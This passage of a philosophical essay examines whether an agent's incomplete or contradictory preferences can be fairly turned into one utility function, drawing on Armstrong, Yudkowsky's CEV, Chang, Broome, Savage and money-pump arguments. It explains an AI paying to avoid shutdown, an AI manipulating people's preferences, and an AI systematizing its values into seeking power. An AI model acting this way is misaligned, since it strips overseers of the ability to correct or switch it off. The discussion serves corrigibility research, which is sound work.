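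Averaging makes most sense when B has a definite but unknown exchange rate. The weights are then probabilities that we can estimate from evidence about B, although we would still have to put the functions on a common scale. If B has no such rate, the weights can't be interpreted as probabilities about it.

### Judging each option by its worst case

Another rule gives each option the lowest score that any function in the utility set assigns to it. Preserve and Research each get 2, Split gets 4, and War gets 0. Split therefore comes first, which restores the compromise, even though Split doesn't have the highest score under any single function in B's utility set.

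The resulting worst-case scores do not form a utility function. The coin flip between Preserve and Research scores 5 under every function in the set, so its worst case is 5, even though Preserve and Research each have a worst case of 2. A successor that treated these scores as utilities would value the coin flip at 2 and rank it below Split, contrary to B's preference. To apply the rule correctly, the successor would have to keep the whole set of utility functions and calculate the worst case separately for each gamble.

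The rule also adds caution, because it judges each option by whichever function scores it lowest. B never said that this function should decide. Judging options by their highest score would give Preserve and Research 8 each and leave Split at 4. We could combine the two rules, but someone would have to choose the weights, and Split beats Preserve and Research only if the lowest score gets more than two thirds of the weight.

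Even a cautious party would need to agree on how to scale the functions. Suppose we multiply every function with t below 0.5 by four. B's preferences stay the same, but the lowest score for Preserve rises to 5, while Split stays at 4 and Research at 2, so the cautious choice is now Preserve.

### Weighing a person's preferences against one another

Stuart Armstrong's method from 2019 tries to take the missing judgements from the person instead of from a formula. It starts with partial preferences. These are comparisons that people make in their own mental picture of a situation while they hold everything else fixed, such as preferring to be rich rather than poor. Each has a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it. The method then builds a utility function in four steps:

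1. Group similar partial preferences and extend each group to all possible situations. A fear of muggers might become a dislike of violence and theft in any possible world.
2. Put the extended preferences on a common scale.
3. Multiply each by its weight and add them up.
4. Let the person's preferences about their own preferences raise or lower the weights. Someone who wishes they were more generous would have their generous preferences count for more.

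The first step fills gaps, and the third settles contradictions by favoring the stronger preference or finding a compromise. People's views about the method itself, such as wanting simple principles to get extra weight, can change how the steps work.

In one of Armstrong's toy examples, the choice of common scale strongly affects which world ranks best. In a world of 100 people, someone thinks that more smiling is always better, but also finds it creepy when almost everyone smiles. The second preference lowers a world's score only when more than 94 people are smiling. Armstrong scales each preference by the difference between its best score and its average score. The second preference gives the same top score to 95 of the 101 possible worlds, so this difference is very small, and dividing by it greatly increases the penalty for the other six. With equal weights, the best world has 94 people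 smiling.

A different scale, such as dividing by the difference between the best and worst scores, could reverse the result. If the person holds the second preference only a hundredth as strongly as the first, the best number of smiling people is still 94 on Armstrong's scale but 100 on the alternative. Armstrong chose his scale because he thinks a preference that rules out only a few worlds should usually succeed in ruling them out. That is a sensible principle for sharing influence, but the person in the example never expressed a view on it.

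Armstrong calls some of his choices arbitrary and says that the method leaves many degrees of freedom. He hopes that these don't matter much, because he wants an adequate utility function, not the best one. Different starting choices may lead to different functions, but a strong preference against a disaster should steer all of them away from it. This hope is reasonable when the aim is to prevent catastrophe. It is less reassuring for a party in a merger, which may lose a great deal if its exchange rate is four times too low, even without a disaster.

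Wei Dai objected to the first step. He values positive conscious experiences, but he does not know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one, so he could not say how to extend this preference to all possible worlds. He saw this as a hard philosophical problem and doubted that standard machine learning could solve it. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do so, but he thought the problem belonged to an earlier stage of his programme, that of working out what people's concepts refer to. He also wondered whether it was necessary to fill the gaps in the partial preferences before combining them.

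Dai also objected that the method assumes there are no moral facts beyond people's attitudes. If such facts exist, a method that preserves people's mistakes could have terrible results. Many people have bad preferences about how to form their preferences, and people who disagree about this cannot all be right. Armstrong replied that, in bad cases, he would give more weight to people's ordinary preferences than to their preferences about preferences. But this leaves the designer to decide which cases are bad.

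The person may also reject the result. Armstrong expects many people would answer "no" to a machine that told them what they really prefer, simply because the machine had told them. He suggests involving people in building the function so that they are more likely to accept it. He also raises the possibility that an AI might subtly manipulate people's preferences towards the function, if its designers were confident the function was safe. Approval gained by manipulation would not pass the endorsement test.

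### What the party would want after reflection

A party might reasonably want a wiser version of itself to fill its gaps. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured together longer. The AI would then act on the wishes these improved people share.

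The idea is easiest to accept when the party has made a factual mistake. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew this, he would ask for box B, so giving him box B gets him what he already wanted.

In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve. He says the reason is that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates no one, so his values need repair. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated wishes do not include killing Steve. Few readers would disagree, but the conclusion depends on putting Fred's wish about what kind of person to be ahead of his wish to kill. Consistency alone does not rule out a procedure that favors the stronger desire, which might reach a different result.

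Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong with an extrapolation. Spread means the result is unpredictable or depends on chance. Muddle means the person's wishes contradict themselves, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. In his first version of the rules, muddle reduced a wish's influence, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Later in the essay he moved these rules out of the starting design, partly because they might make it too hard to change the system.

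Reflection can have many endpoints because information does not always settle what to value. Party B could learn everything about wetlands and mathematics and still have to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The order of learning might also matter. If B spent a thousand years studying ecosystems and then a thousand years studying science, what it came to love in the first period could affect how it responded to the second. Reversing the order might lead B to a different exchange rate, even though it would know the same facts in the end.

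Someone therefore has to choose the procedure. It might call for calm or vivid imagination, and might let B reflect alone or argue with copies of itself. Each choice can favour some values over others. B could choose, but its preferences about procedures may also have gaps, and it may approve a procedure that locks in its current mistakes. Asking the reflective version of B does not help either, because an agent that has changed will very likely approve of whatever changed it.

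Yudkowsky recognises that different starting definitions might lead to different stable endpoints, each the best by its own standard. He accepts this as long as the resulting future is a good place to live. He also admits that choosing to hand decisions to humanity "is still a decision."

The best reply is that reflection can be useful without leading to a single endpoint. Suppose every procedure B finds reasonable ends with t between 0.65 and 0.75. The procedures give different exchange rates, but they all rank Preserve first, then Split, then Research, then War. B's successor could act on this ranking without anyone choosing a procedure. If the endpoints run from 0.35 to 0.7 instead, War still ranks last under every procedure, but the other three outcomes remain unranked.

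Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this. Where the extrapolation diverges, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide, and an early version of the AI should stop or ask its programmers instead of guessing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary of the proposal, likewise limits the AI to what most people would predictably want after extrapolation. For example, nearly everyone might agree that the AI should not turn them into paperclips, while disagreeing about much else. This kind of extrapolation avoids taking a side on the remaining gaps by leaving them unfilled, so it may not produce the single utility function that a complete-first merger needs.

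### What "neutral" can mean

If more information would lead the party to only one resolution of a gap, as with Fred's box, a rule can be right or wrong about it. Neutrality becomes a problem when the party's values allow several resolutions.

"Neutral" can mean more than "chosen by the party". A rule can also be neutral between values, meaning that relabelling them or changing their units makes no difference. If a rule for B may use only the two extreme exchange rates, the geometric mean is the only rule that meets this standard, so symmetry alone gives a rate of 1.

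A rule can also be neutral between the parties if both accept it without knowing whom it will help. Yudkowsky applies a similar standard when he says he would delete people's own names from any advice they gave him about what an AI should do. In a merger, this ignorance would stop a rival from choosing the value of t that suited it best.

Neither kind of neutrality makes the answer the party's own. A coin toss between two candidates is fair, but it does not reveal which one a voter prefers. For the nurse, a rule that treated "better" and "worse" symmetrically would put the ship between the two ward jobs, making it worth more than the original job, but by less than £100 a year. She might find this absurdly precise, and the rule's symmetry would give her no reason to accept it.

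Letting the party choose is not neutral either, because the party is deciding something that its values left open, whether all at once or through commitments it makes over time. The order of the questions or an arbitrary number that someone mentions first may influence its choice. But the party, unlike a formula, has the authority to settle its own values. To exercise that authority, it needs to see the ranking a rule would produce, and the rankings other reasonable rules would produce, before it agrees. B might approve of averaging in principle and still refuse the result when it learns that one average puts Preserve first and another puts Research first.

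## Can a gap or a conflict be part of what a party values?

So far we have treated a gap as a missing answer that a rule, or the party itself, might supply. Some philosophers think that certain gaps have no missing answer. They argue that a party may refuse to compare two things because of how it values them, so filling the gap changes what it values. Their opponents reply that most gaps come from ignorance or vague language, and that most contradictions are mistakes the party would be glad to correct.

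### Putting a price on a friend

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people can have certain relationships only if they refuse to compare them with money. If someone offered you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month, you would probably refuse, and you would resent the suggestion that you might accept. Raz thought these reactions, like respect for the other person, are part of being a spouse or a friend.

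Ruth Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reconstructs Raz's reasoning as an argument by elimination. The refusal expresses a high regard for the friendship, so it must rest on some belief about how friendship and money compare. Believing that the friendship is worse than the money, or equally good, would not support such regard. Raz also rules out the belief that it is better, because people who believed that would happily buy friendships, and friends are no more willing to buy than to sell. This leaves only the belief that friendship and money are incomparable.

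Raz objected only to some exchanges. Many people move away from their friends for a better-paid job without betraying anyone, because work and friendship are both parts of a life and people may balance them in their own way. Raz also denied that friendship outranks money. If it did, people who chose money over companionship would be acting against reason, and he thought they were making no mistake. In his view, the life they had chosen might be good in other ways, but it left them incapable of friendship.

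If Raz is right, a party that values friendship in this way would stop doing so if it stated an exchange rate between friendship and money. Giving friendship a very large number does not help, because that still ranks friendship above money.

Chang doubts that judging a friendship to be worth more than a dollar makes someone unfit to be a friend. She also imagines a person who first considers whether friendship and money are comparable when someone asks her. The person's answer might show which philosophical theory she accepts, but it could hardly show that none of her past friendships were really friendships.

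These objections count against Raz's claim about belief, but not against the refusal to sell. A utility function can preserve that refusal by scoring "sold a friend" far below "moved away from a friend". A successor using this function would turn down the offer of cash and still let people move for work. But it would have an exchange rate between friendship and money, which a party that shared Raz's view would object to.

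### Small improvements

Chang's own case for gaps does not depend on what friends believe. Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) asks you to taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and then reasons as follows:

1. Neither dessert tastes better to you than the other.
2. The pie tastes better with whipped cream than without.
3. The pie with cream still doesn't taste better to you than the sorbet.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally good, anything better than the plain pie would also be better than the sorbet. The pie with cream is better than the plain pie but not better than the sorbet, so the two desserts are not equally good.
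5. The sorbet is therefore neither better than the plain pie, nor worse, nor exactly as good.

The nurse's judgements about the ward job and the hospital ship follow the same pattern, which no completion can keep. Suppose she cannot rank the ship against the ward job with any pay rise from nothing to £3,000 a year. In whole pounds, that gives 3,001 versions of the ward job, and she prefers each to the one that pays a pound less. A completion can therefore tie the ship with at most one version, so it must rank the ship above or below at least 3,000 of them.

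Every completion also creates a sharp threshold, though different completions put it in different places. If a completion values the ship as much as the ward job plus £1,200, the nurse's completed preferences favour the ship when the ward job's rise is £1,199 and the ward job when it is £1,201. A £2 difference now changes which job she prefers, although a rise of thousands of pounds did not sway her before.

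### A difference that favours neither side

Chang uses the term "parity" for the relation between the sorbet and the pie. Two options are on a par when they differ in value but the difference favours neither. Equally good options have a difference of zero, and incomparable options have no difference in value, not even a difference of zero.

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) argues that such options are comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) explains her reasoning with a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the sculptor at the bottom. A small step up the line should not make him incomparable with the next sculptor, so he is comparable with everyone in it, including Michelangelo. Critics have questioned this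 argument. Chang admits that it resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to destroy a heap, but she argues that the resemblance is misleading.

Chang doubts that standard utility functions can adequately model rational preferences if parity exists. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, she argues that giving each option a range of values instead of a single number does not capture parity either. Party B's utility set leaves the right pairs unranked, but it does not show whether B regards the options in each pair as on a par or incomparable.

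That distinction affects who may fill the gap. Chang thinks that when an agent's reasons leave two options on a par, the agent can create a new reason by committing itself to one of them. The nurse might commit herself to a life at sea and so make the ship the right choice for her. Only she can make that commitment, even if a rival or a formula could predict it. So on Chang's account, this kind of gap can close without any loss to the party if the party closes it itself.

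### A gap by design

Elliott Thornley has proposed giving AI agents a gap on purpose. A capable agent with goals may resist being shut down, because it cannot pursue its goals afterwards. Making it exactly indifferent to shutdown is difficult, since any small improvement in its prospects if it is shut down, or if it stays on, would make it seek shutdown or resist it. Thornley would instead train the agent to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length. It might prefer a ten-step life that earns its user $20 to a ten-step life that earns $10, but it would have no preference between a ten-step life and a twenty-step life. Unlike the nurse's gap, which closes if the ward job pays enough, this gap would remain whatever each life earned.

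Here "preference" describes behaviour only. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if its choice varies at random. Thornley's training method gives an agent less reward when it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length. He and his co-authors found that the method worked well on simple agents.

Suppose such an agent will earn $10 if someone shuts it down early and $100 otherwise, and the chance of an early shutdown is 50%. For $1 it can cut that chance to 10%. An agent that maximises expected earnings compares

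- not paying: 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $100 = $55
- paying: 0.1 × $9 + 0.9 × $99 = $90

and pays to avoid being shut down. Thornley's agent compares short lives only with short lives and long lives only with long ones. Paying leaves it with $9 instead of $10 in a short life and $99 instead of $100 in a long one, so it keeps its dollar. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, an agent with this gap ignores the chances of different lengths in just this way.

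No utility function can reproduce this behaviour in general. If the function scored the long life with $100 above the short life with $10, the agent would give up a little to make the long life more likely. If it scored the long life lower, the agent would give up a little to bring shutdown forward. The agent does neither, so the two scores must be equal. By the same reasoning, a long life with $101 must also score the same as the short life with $10. The function then gives $100 and $101 the same score in a long life, although the agent prefers more money.

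Making this agent coherent would therefore remove the property its designers wanted. It would also violate some of the agent's existing preferences between gambles, such as its preference for keeping the dollar, so no utility function counts as a completion of its preferences. This would mainly harm the people who rely on being able to switch the agent off. The agent itself might not object, so asking only the agent could miss the harm.

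### Is there a coherent agent underneath?

When a party's preferences contradict each other, they can't all be satisfied. Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this approach assumes a coherent agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and they see no good psychological grounds for believing that such an agent exists.

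Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked students to value a coffee mug. Students who had just been given the mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between the mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. Having just been given a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from the experiment whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

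To test the idea of a hidden answer, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. They give him unlimited attention, knowledge, intelligence and self-control, and call this version of him SuperReasoner. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which matters more, he can still follow the display without making a reasoning error. If someone insists that he have a fixed preference, he will have to invent one, and it would be odd to call that Joe's true preference.

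The argument has limits, and Infante and colleagues accept some of them. They agree that we can reasonably call it a mistake to choose a more expensive household energy tariff for exactly the same product, as some shoppers do. The philosopher Daniel Hausman replies that we can often identify a person's considered preference without supposing that an inner agent exists. For example, if someone cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets each one, we can infer from these attitudes that she would rather have fruit.

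Hausman's reply works when a person's other attitudes all support the same answer, but it doesn't settle the price of the mug. If one person held both valuations, we could lower the first by $4 or raise the second by $4, and either repair would change her preferences by the same amount. As with the ornament shopper, a more careful search for her "real" preferences would not solve the problem.

### The reasons behind a ranking

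Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that utility functions leave out both the gaps in a person's preferences and the reasons behind them. Their example is someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a rich country with no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better, but a utility function has to rank the two or tie them. Even if she does rank them, the function does not record why.

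Their alternative describes a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options under separate concepts, such as honesty, helpfulness or beauty. She then combines those evaluations as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked, and finally she chooses. A utility function replaces the second step with one that always ranks every option, and it drops the concepts used in the first.

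The reasons behind a party's values matter when a successor meets a case that nobody anticipated. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a ranking cannot easily show that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. Suppose one party values honesty for that reason, and another because lying disrespects the person deceived. They may rank familiar cases identically. But if a lie would never come to light, the first party may see little harm in it, while the second will object to it as strongly as to any other lie. A successor that learned only their shared ranking could not predict this disagreement.

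This loss can also happen without coherentizing. A utility set records gaps but not reasons, and even a perfectly coherent party loses its reasons if it supplies only numbers. A utility function that covered every possible outcome would include the undetected lie and so give the right answer. But in practice someone has to build the function from a limited number of cases, and whoever extends it to new cases needs to know what the party cared about.

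### When filling a gap only settles it

Ignorance can produce the same pattern as the sorbet and the pie. If the nurse has never been to sea, she may think the ship could be worth anything from £5,000 less to £5,000 more than the ward job. An extra £100 will not settle her choice, even if one job is in fact much better for her. She would then learn something about what she already values if her gap were filled correctly.

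Chang chose the example of desserts to meet this objection. You have the final say on what tastes better to you right now, so there is no hidden fact for you to discover. This reply is convincing for tastes, and perhaps for comparing two kinds of pain, but it is weaker for careers, where people often misjudge what they will enjoy. *Hard Choices* concedes that people facing hard choices are usually ignorant of something, and claims only that ignorance need not be what makes the choice hard.

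The philosopher John Broome explains many apparent gaps as vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with Raz's example of a choice between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer. Compared with a given musical career, the worst possible legal careers are clearly worse and the best are clearly better. Between them is a zone in which neither career seems better. Broome holds that within this zone it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. People who believe in real incomparability hold that it is false that the legal career is better.

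Broome's argument relies on the principle that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Suppose the zone contains truly incomparable careers but has a blurred upper edge. For a legal career on that edge, it is false that the musical career is better, and neither true nor false that the legal career is better. The principle then implies that the legal career is better, so the edge is not blurred. Broome thinks such comparisons do have blurred edges, so he concludes that the whole zone is vague.

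Philosophers have produced many counterexamples to this principle, which makes the argument less convincing. Supporters of the vagueness view also have a simpler argument. Everyone accepts that evaluative words can be vague, so if vagueness explains the examples, we don't need to posit incomparability or a new relation such as parity.

On this view, we can interpret each function in Party B's utility set as one acceptable way to make "better" precise. Choosing t = 0.5 is like setting the voting age at 18. Another number would have been just as defensible, and the choice contradicts nothing that B values. But Broome also argues that a zone of vagueness can be wide and important. B might accept that some value of t has to be chosen and still care a great deal about who chooses it.

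### Errors and forced choices

The economist and statistician Leonard Savage gave a well-known example of someone who wanted a contradiction removed. In one choice, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In another, he preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. These preferences conflict in the same way as the two popular answers to the $2,400 gambles.

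Savage then imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decided every gamble. In each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took, so only the other 11 could matter. On those 11 tickets, each choice was between a certain $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain money, so he reversed his second preference and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

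Infante and colleagues point out that Savage introduced a third choice and trusted his reaction to it more than his reactions to the first two. A different line of thought might have led him to reverse his first preference instead. So his repair was not the only reasonable one, but a party can endorse a repair without believing it is the only reasonable one. Savage knew which preference he was giving up and why, and he was content to lose it.

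Defenders of coherentizing can also point out that a party with gaps still has to act. The nurse, for example, will end up in one job or the other. In a discussion of Richard Ngo's *Value systematization*, a commenter observes that when two moral rules conflict, people who live by them hesitate and then pick one, which suggests they had a way of weighing the rules all along.

Choosing does not require a ranking, however. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that is no worse than any other. The nurse can take the ship job because it is no worse than the ward job, without preferring it. We can't infer from her choice what she would have done if the ward job had paid £500 more, but with a utility function we could work out the answer to that and every similar question.

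### Simplifying values

An agent might also remove gaps and conflicts in its values by finding a simpler value underlying them. Ngo, an AI researcher, calls this value systematization and defines it as learning to represent earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, where people begin with ordinary moral intuitions and come to care mainly about maximising welfare.

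Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, his term for preserving existing values. An agent that keeps its concrete values leaves them underdefined. It may have no procedure for resolving conflicts between them and no clear definition of lying. An agent that simplifies its values can settle these questions, but its old values may change greatly. Someone who cared about honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its results, and start lying whenever it is useful. An AI that valued curiosity and access to tools might systematize them into the goal of gaining power over the world. One that valued human morality and cooperation with other AIs might arrive at benevolence towards other agents. Ngo agrees that the idea is speculative.

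The same commenter asks why an agent would make such a change. If it values X, Y and Z, and finds a simpler value W that usually leads to all three, it can use W as a shortcut and check now and then that the shortcut still works. For example, someone who loves Alice and Bob may try to improve the whole economy because the two of them live in it, without coming to love the economy itself. The commenter accepts that people often drift from their original values to the shortcut, but thinks an ideal agent would never forget which was which.

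Ngo replies that a broader concept can change the narrower ones it explains. Before Darwin, people had a confused idea that organisms suited their environments. After Darwin, they recognised that the idea had never been well defined and replaced it. A capable agent might likewise notice that some of its values don't make sense as they stand and correct them. He accepts that an agent with a perfect model of the world would keep its shortcuts as shortcuts.

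The commenter's objection is a good one for an agent that keeps its own values, but a merger weakens it. An agent can check W against X, Y and Z only while it still has them. If it submits W as its utility function and hands its resources to a successor, the successor will pursue W as one of its final goals, even though W was only a harmless shortcut in the original agent's reasoning.

### Applying the three tests

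The table shows how replacing each kind of gap or conflict with a single utility function fares on the ranking, gap and endorsement tests.

| What the party has | Keeps its rankings? | Keeps its gaps? | Would the party endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap from ignorance | Yes | No | Probably, if the answer matches what it would learn |
| A gap from vagueness | Yes | No | Perhaps, if it accepts where the line falls |
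| Options on a par | Yes | No | Only if it makes the commitment itself |
| A refusal to compare | Yes | No | No |
| Thornley's designed gap | Not for gambles | No | Unclear, and its designers would object |
| A contradiction it regards as an error | No | No gap to keep | Yes |
| A contradiction between values it wants to keep | No | No gap to keep | No |
| Concrete values replaced by a simpler one | Often not | No | Only if it prizes simplicity enough |

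Savage was happy with his repair even though it failed the ranking test, while someone who shares Raz's view of friendship may be appalled by a completion that keeps every ranking. Neither the ranking test nor the gap test separates the first four rows, so we can't tell what a party's gaps are like just from knowing which pairs it leaves unranked. Philosophers still disagree about which row many ordinary cases belong in, and a party may be unsure where its own cases belong.

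Wrongly filling a gap in a party's values may be harder to undo than wrongly leaving one open. If the party had reason to keep the gap, and it hands everything to a successor after we fill it, there may be nobody left who would want to reopen it. If we leave open a gap that came from ignorance, the party can still fill it after learning more, though it may lose some opportunities in the meantime.

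## Would the agent have become coherent anyway?

We can blame a merger for changing a party's values only if those values would otherwise have stayed as they were. Suppose the nurse was going to settle on the ward or the ship within a year, whatever anyone did. An employer who makes her decide today isn't to blame for closing the gap in her preferences, because it was about to close anyway, but may have affected which job she ends up preferring. In the same way, if a party would soon have acquired a utility function through rationality or self-interest, coherentizing only brings the change forward, though it may produce a different utility function from the one the party would have reached alone.

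The usual reason for expecting agents to become coherent is that incoherent agents lose things they value.

### Paying to go in a circle

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with a professor in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. But she prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post, because each step up brings more prestige for slightly less money. The dean knows her preferences, so the money pump that worked on the stamp collector works on her too. He charges her $20 for each of three swaps, from the full professorship to the assistant post, then to the associate post, then back to the full professorship. She ends up with the offer she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

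A professor who knows which swaps are coming can avoid paying to end up back where she started. She knows she would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would lead her back to the full professorship. She prefers the assistant post to that, so she refuses the second swap. If the dean then stops offering swaps, she has paid $20 for a job she wanted more than her original one.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to go away. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post for free in place of the full professorship, and if she refuses that too, he will offer her the assistant post for free. She again works backwards:

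- At the last offer, she would take the assistant post, because she prefers it to the full professorship.
- At the offer before that, she is really choosing between the associate and assistant posts, so she would take the associate post.
- At the start, she is really choosing between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20. She prefers the full professorship, so she pays.

She could have kept her contract for free by refusing every offer, but she knows she wouldn't refuse. If small changes in pay don't affect her preferences, a longer series of offers can cost her more than a million dollars.

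Her preferences force every step, so she can escape only by acting against one of them or giving one up. This is a reason to repair a cycle, but, as with the ornament shopper, it doesn't determine which preference she should drop.

### Losing without being forced to

The nurse's gap is less dangerous. Swapping to the ship and then back to the original ward job could cost her £100 a year, but she could refuse either swap without acting against a preference. Anyone trying to exploit her also takes a risk, because she might stay on the ship.

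Gustafsson has a stronger version that uses four offers. We can run it on Party B, whose weight on wilderness, t, ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. B starts with 10 units of wilderness. A trader makes these offers in order, each in exchange for all 10 units, and stops as soon as B accepts one:

1. 9 units of wilderness
2. 8 units of wilderness
3. 10 units of knowledge
4. 9 units of knowledge

B cannot rank any of these amounts of knowledge against 8, 9 or 10 units of wilderness. Gustafsson argues that an agent in this position should be cautious. It should avoid a choice that might end in something worse than the alternative and cannot end in anything better. Working backwards, B reasons as follows:

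- At the fourth offer, it might take the 9 knowledge or keep the 10 wilderness, since it ranks neither above the other.
- At the third, refusing 10 knowledge might leave it with 9 knowledge and cannot get it anything it prefers to 10. It accepts.
- At the second, it is choosing between 8 wilderness now and 10 knowledge at the next offer. It might do either.
- At the first, refusing 9 wilderness might leave it with 8 and cannot get it anything it prefers to 9. It accepts.

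B gives up a unit of wilderness that it could have kept without losing anything else. The argument assumes that B ignores options it has already turned down. Gustafsson defends this assumption by comparing those options to sunk costs, which should not influence later choices.

### Remembering what you turned down

Elliott Thornley rejects that assumption in *There are no coherence theorems*. He suggests that an agent with gaps can follow a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it turned down earlier. Once the nurse has given up the improved ward job for the ship, she refuses to swap the ship for the original ward job. She doesn't rank the ship against the original ward job, so refusing doesn't go against any of her preferences.

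The policy also protects B against the four offers. B would refuse 8 wilderness after turning down 9, and 9 knowledge after turning down 10. If it refuses the first offer, it will therefore end up with either 10 wilderness or 10 knowledge. Neither is worse than 9 wilderness, so caution no longer gives B a reason to accept the first offer.

Thornley shows that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it looks ahead. The policy could require this only by ruling out one option and leaving an even worse one. Both options would then be worse than something the agent had already turned down, and an agent that looked ahead would have avoided that position.

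None of the theorems that Thornley checked proves that agents without utility functions are open to avoidable losses, although people in AI safety commonly cite them as proof. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects four conditions on preferences to a utility function, but it is not about losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone can lose money on a set of bets if their degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but the arguments do not restrict preferences. The complete class theorem does concern avoidable losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

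One commenter on Thornley's post finds completeness reasonable and asks for an example of a powerful, economically useful system with gaps in its preferences. The request is fair, and the agents that Thornley and his co-authors have trained to have gaps are too simple to qualify. But a lack of examples does not show that gaps put an agent at a disadvantage.

Gustafsson's reply about sunk costs is also less damaging than it looks, because it concerns what rationality requires, while Thornley is asking what advanced AIs will do. An agent that benefits from a policy may follow it whether or not philosophers consider its reasons rational. Many theorists deny that rationality requires completeness. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Savage, Aumann, Bewley and Mandler among them, and Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that preferences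 need only avoid the cycles that would make it impossible to complete them.

Thornley's policy can't protect the professor. When she holds the associate post and the dean offers her the full professorship for $20, she can refuse only by acting against one of her preferences. Self-interest therefore gives a party a stronger reason to remove contradictions from its preferences than to fill gaps in them.

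### Committing in advance

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that a party with gaps in its preferences might still fill them to avoid missing gains. They treat the party as a committee in which each member has its own utility function and can veto any change. The members can often do better by agreeing in advance to accept some changes they would otherwise veto.

Suppose B expects two offers and keeps what it has unless a change scores higher on every function in its utility set. The table shows how each offer would change B's score at the two ends of its range.

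| What B accepts | Change at t = 0.2 | Change at t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Give 3 wilderness for 2 knowledge | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Give 2 knowledge for 6 wilderness | −0.4 | +4.4 |
| Both | +0.6 | +2.4 |

If B considers the offers one at a time, it refuses both. Together they would give it 3 more units of wilderness and no less knowledge, which is an improvement under every function. B therefore gains by committing, before either offer arrives, to accept both.

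A single utility function would accept each offer on its own merits only if t is between 0.25 and 0.4. B now acts as if a unit of wilderness is worth between a third and two thirds of a unit of knowledge, although its original range was from a quarter of a unit to four units.

If wilderness and knowledge are swapped in the two offers, B can give 3 knowledge for 2 wilderness, and 2 wilderness for 6 knowledge. Accepting both leaves it with 3 more units of knowledge, so it again gains by committing in advance. This time, its behaviour fits only values of t between 0.6 and 0.75.

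B had the same preferences in both cases and differed only in the offers it expected, but the functions that fit its behaviour ranked Research first in one case and Preserve first in the other. Strangely, B acted as if it cared more about knowledge when it expected the offers that brought it more wilderness.

More offers can narrow the range further. If B can also choose between policies at random, then any policy that no other policy beats under every function is optimal for some single value of t. This is why Wentworth and Lorell expect that an agent that never wastes an opportunity will act like one with a utility function.

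To gain in this way, B has to predict its opportunities and keep its commitment. If the second offer never comes, B will have given up 3 wilderness for 2 knowledge, which is a loss according to some of its functions.

### Does choosing a plan fill the gap?

Sami Petersen argues in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion depends on their agent looking only one step ahead and keeping a default option unless it prefers another. Petersen's agent instead compares whole plans, using a rule adapted from Bradley. It rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan, along with any plan it considers exactly as good as one it has ruled out. It can then choose any plan that remains, as long as it doesn't switch to one that was worse than another plan it could have followed earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure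 loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about the future.

For B's original pair of offers, the rule excludes only the plan of refusing both, which is worse than accepting both. B can still choose any of the other three plans:

- Giving 3 wilderness for 2 knowledge and refusing the other offer fits t from 0.2 to 0.25.
- Accepting both fits t from 0.25 to 0.4.
- Giving 2 knowledge for 6 wilderness and refusing the other offer fits t from 0.4 to 0.8.

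Between them, these plans cover B's whole range. B can avoid waste without ruling out any exchange rate in advance.

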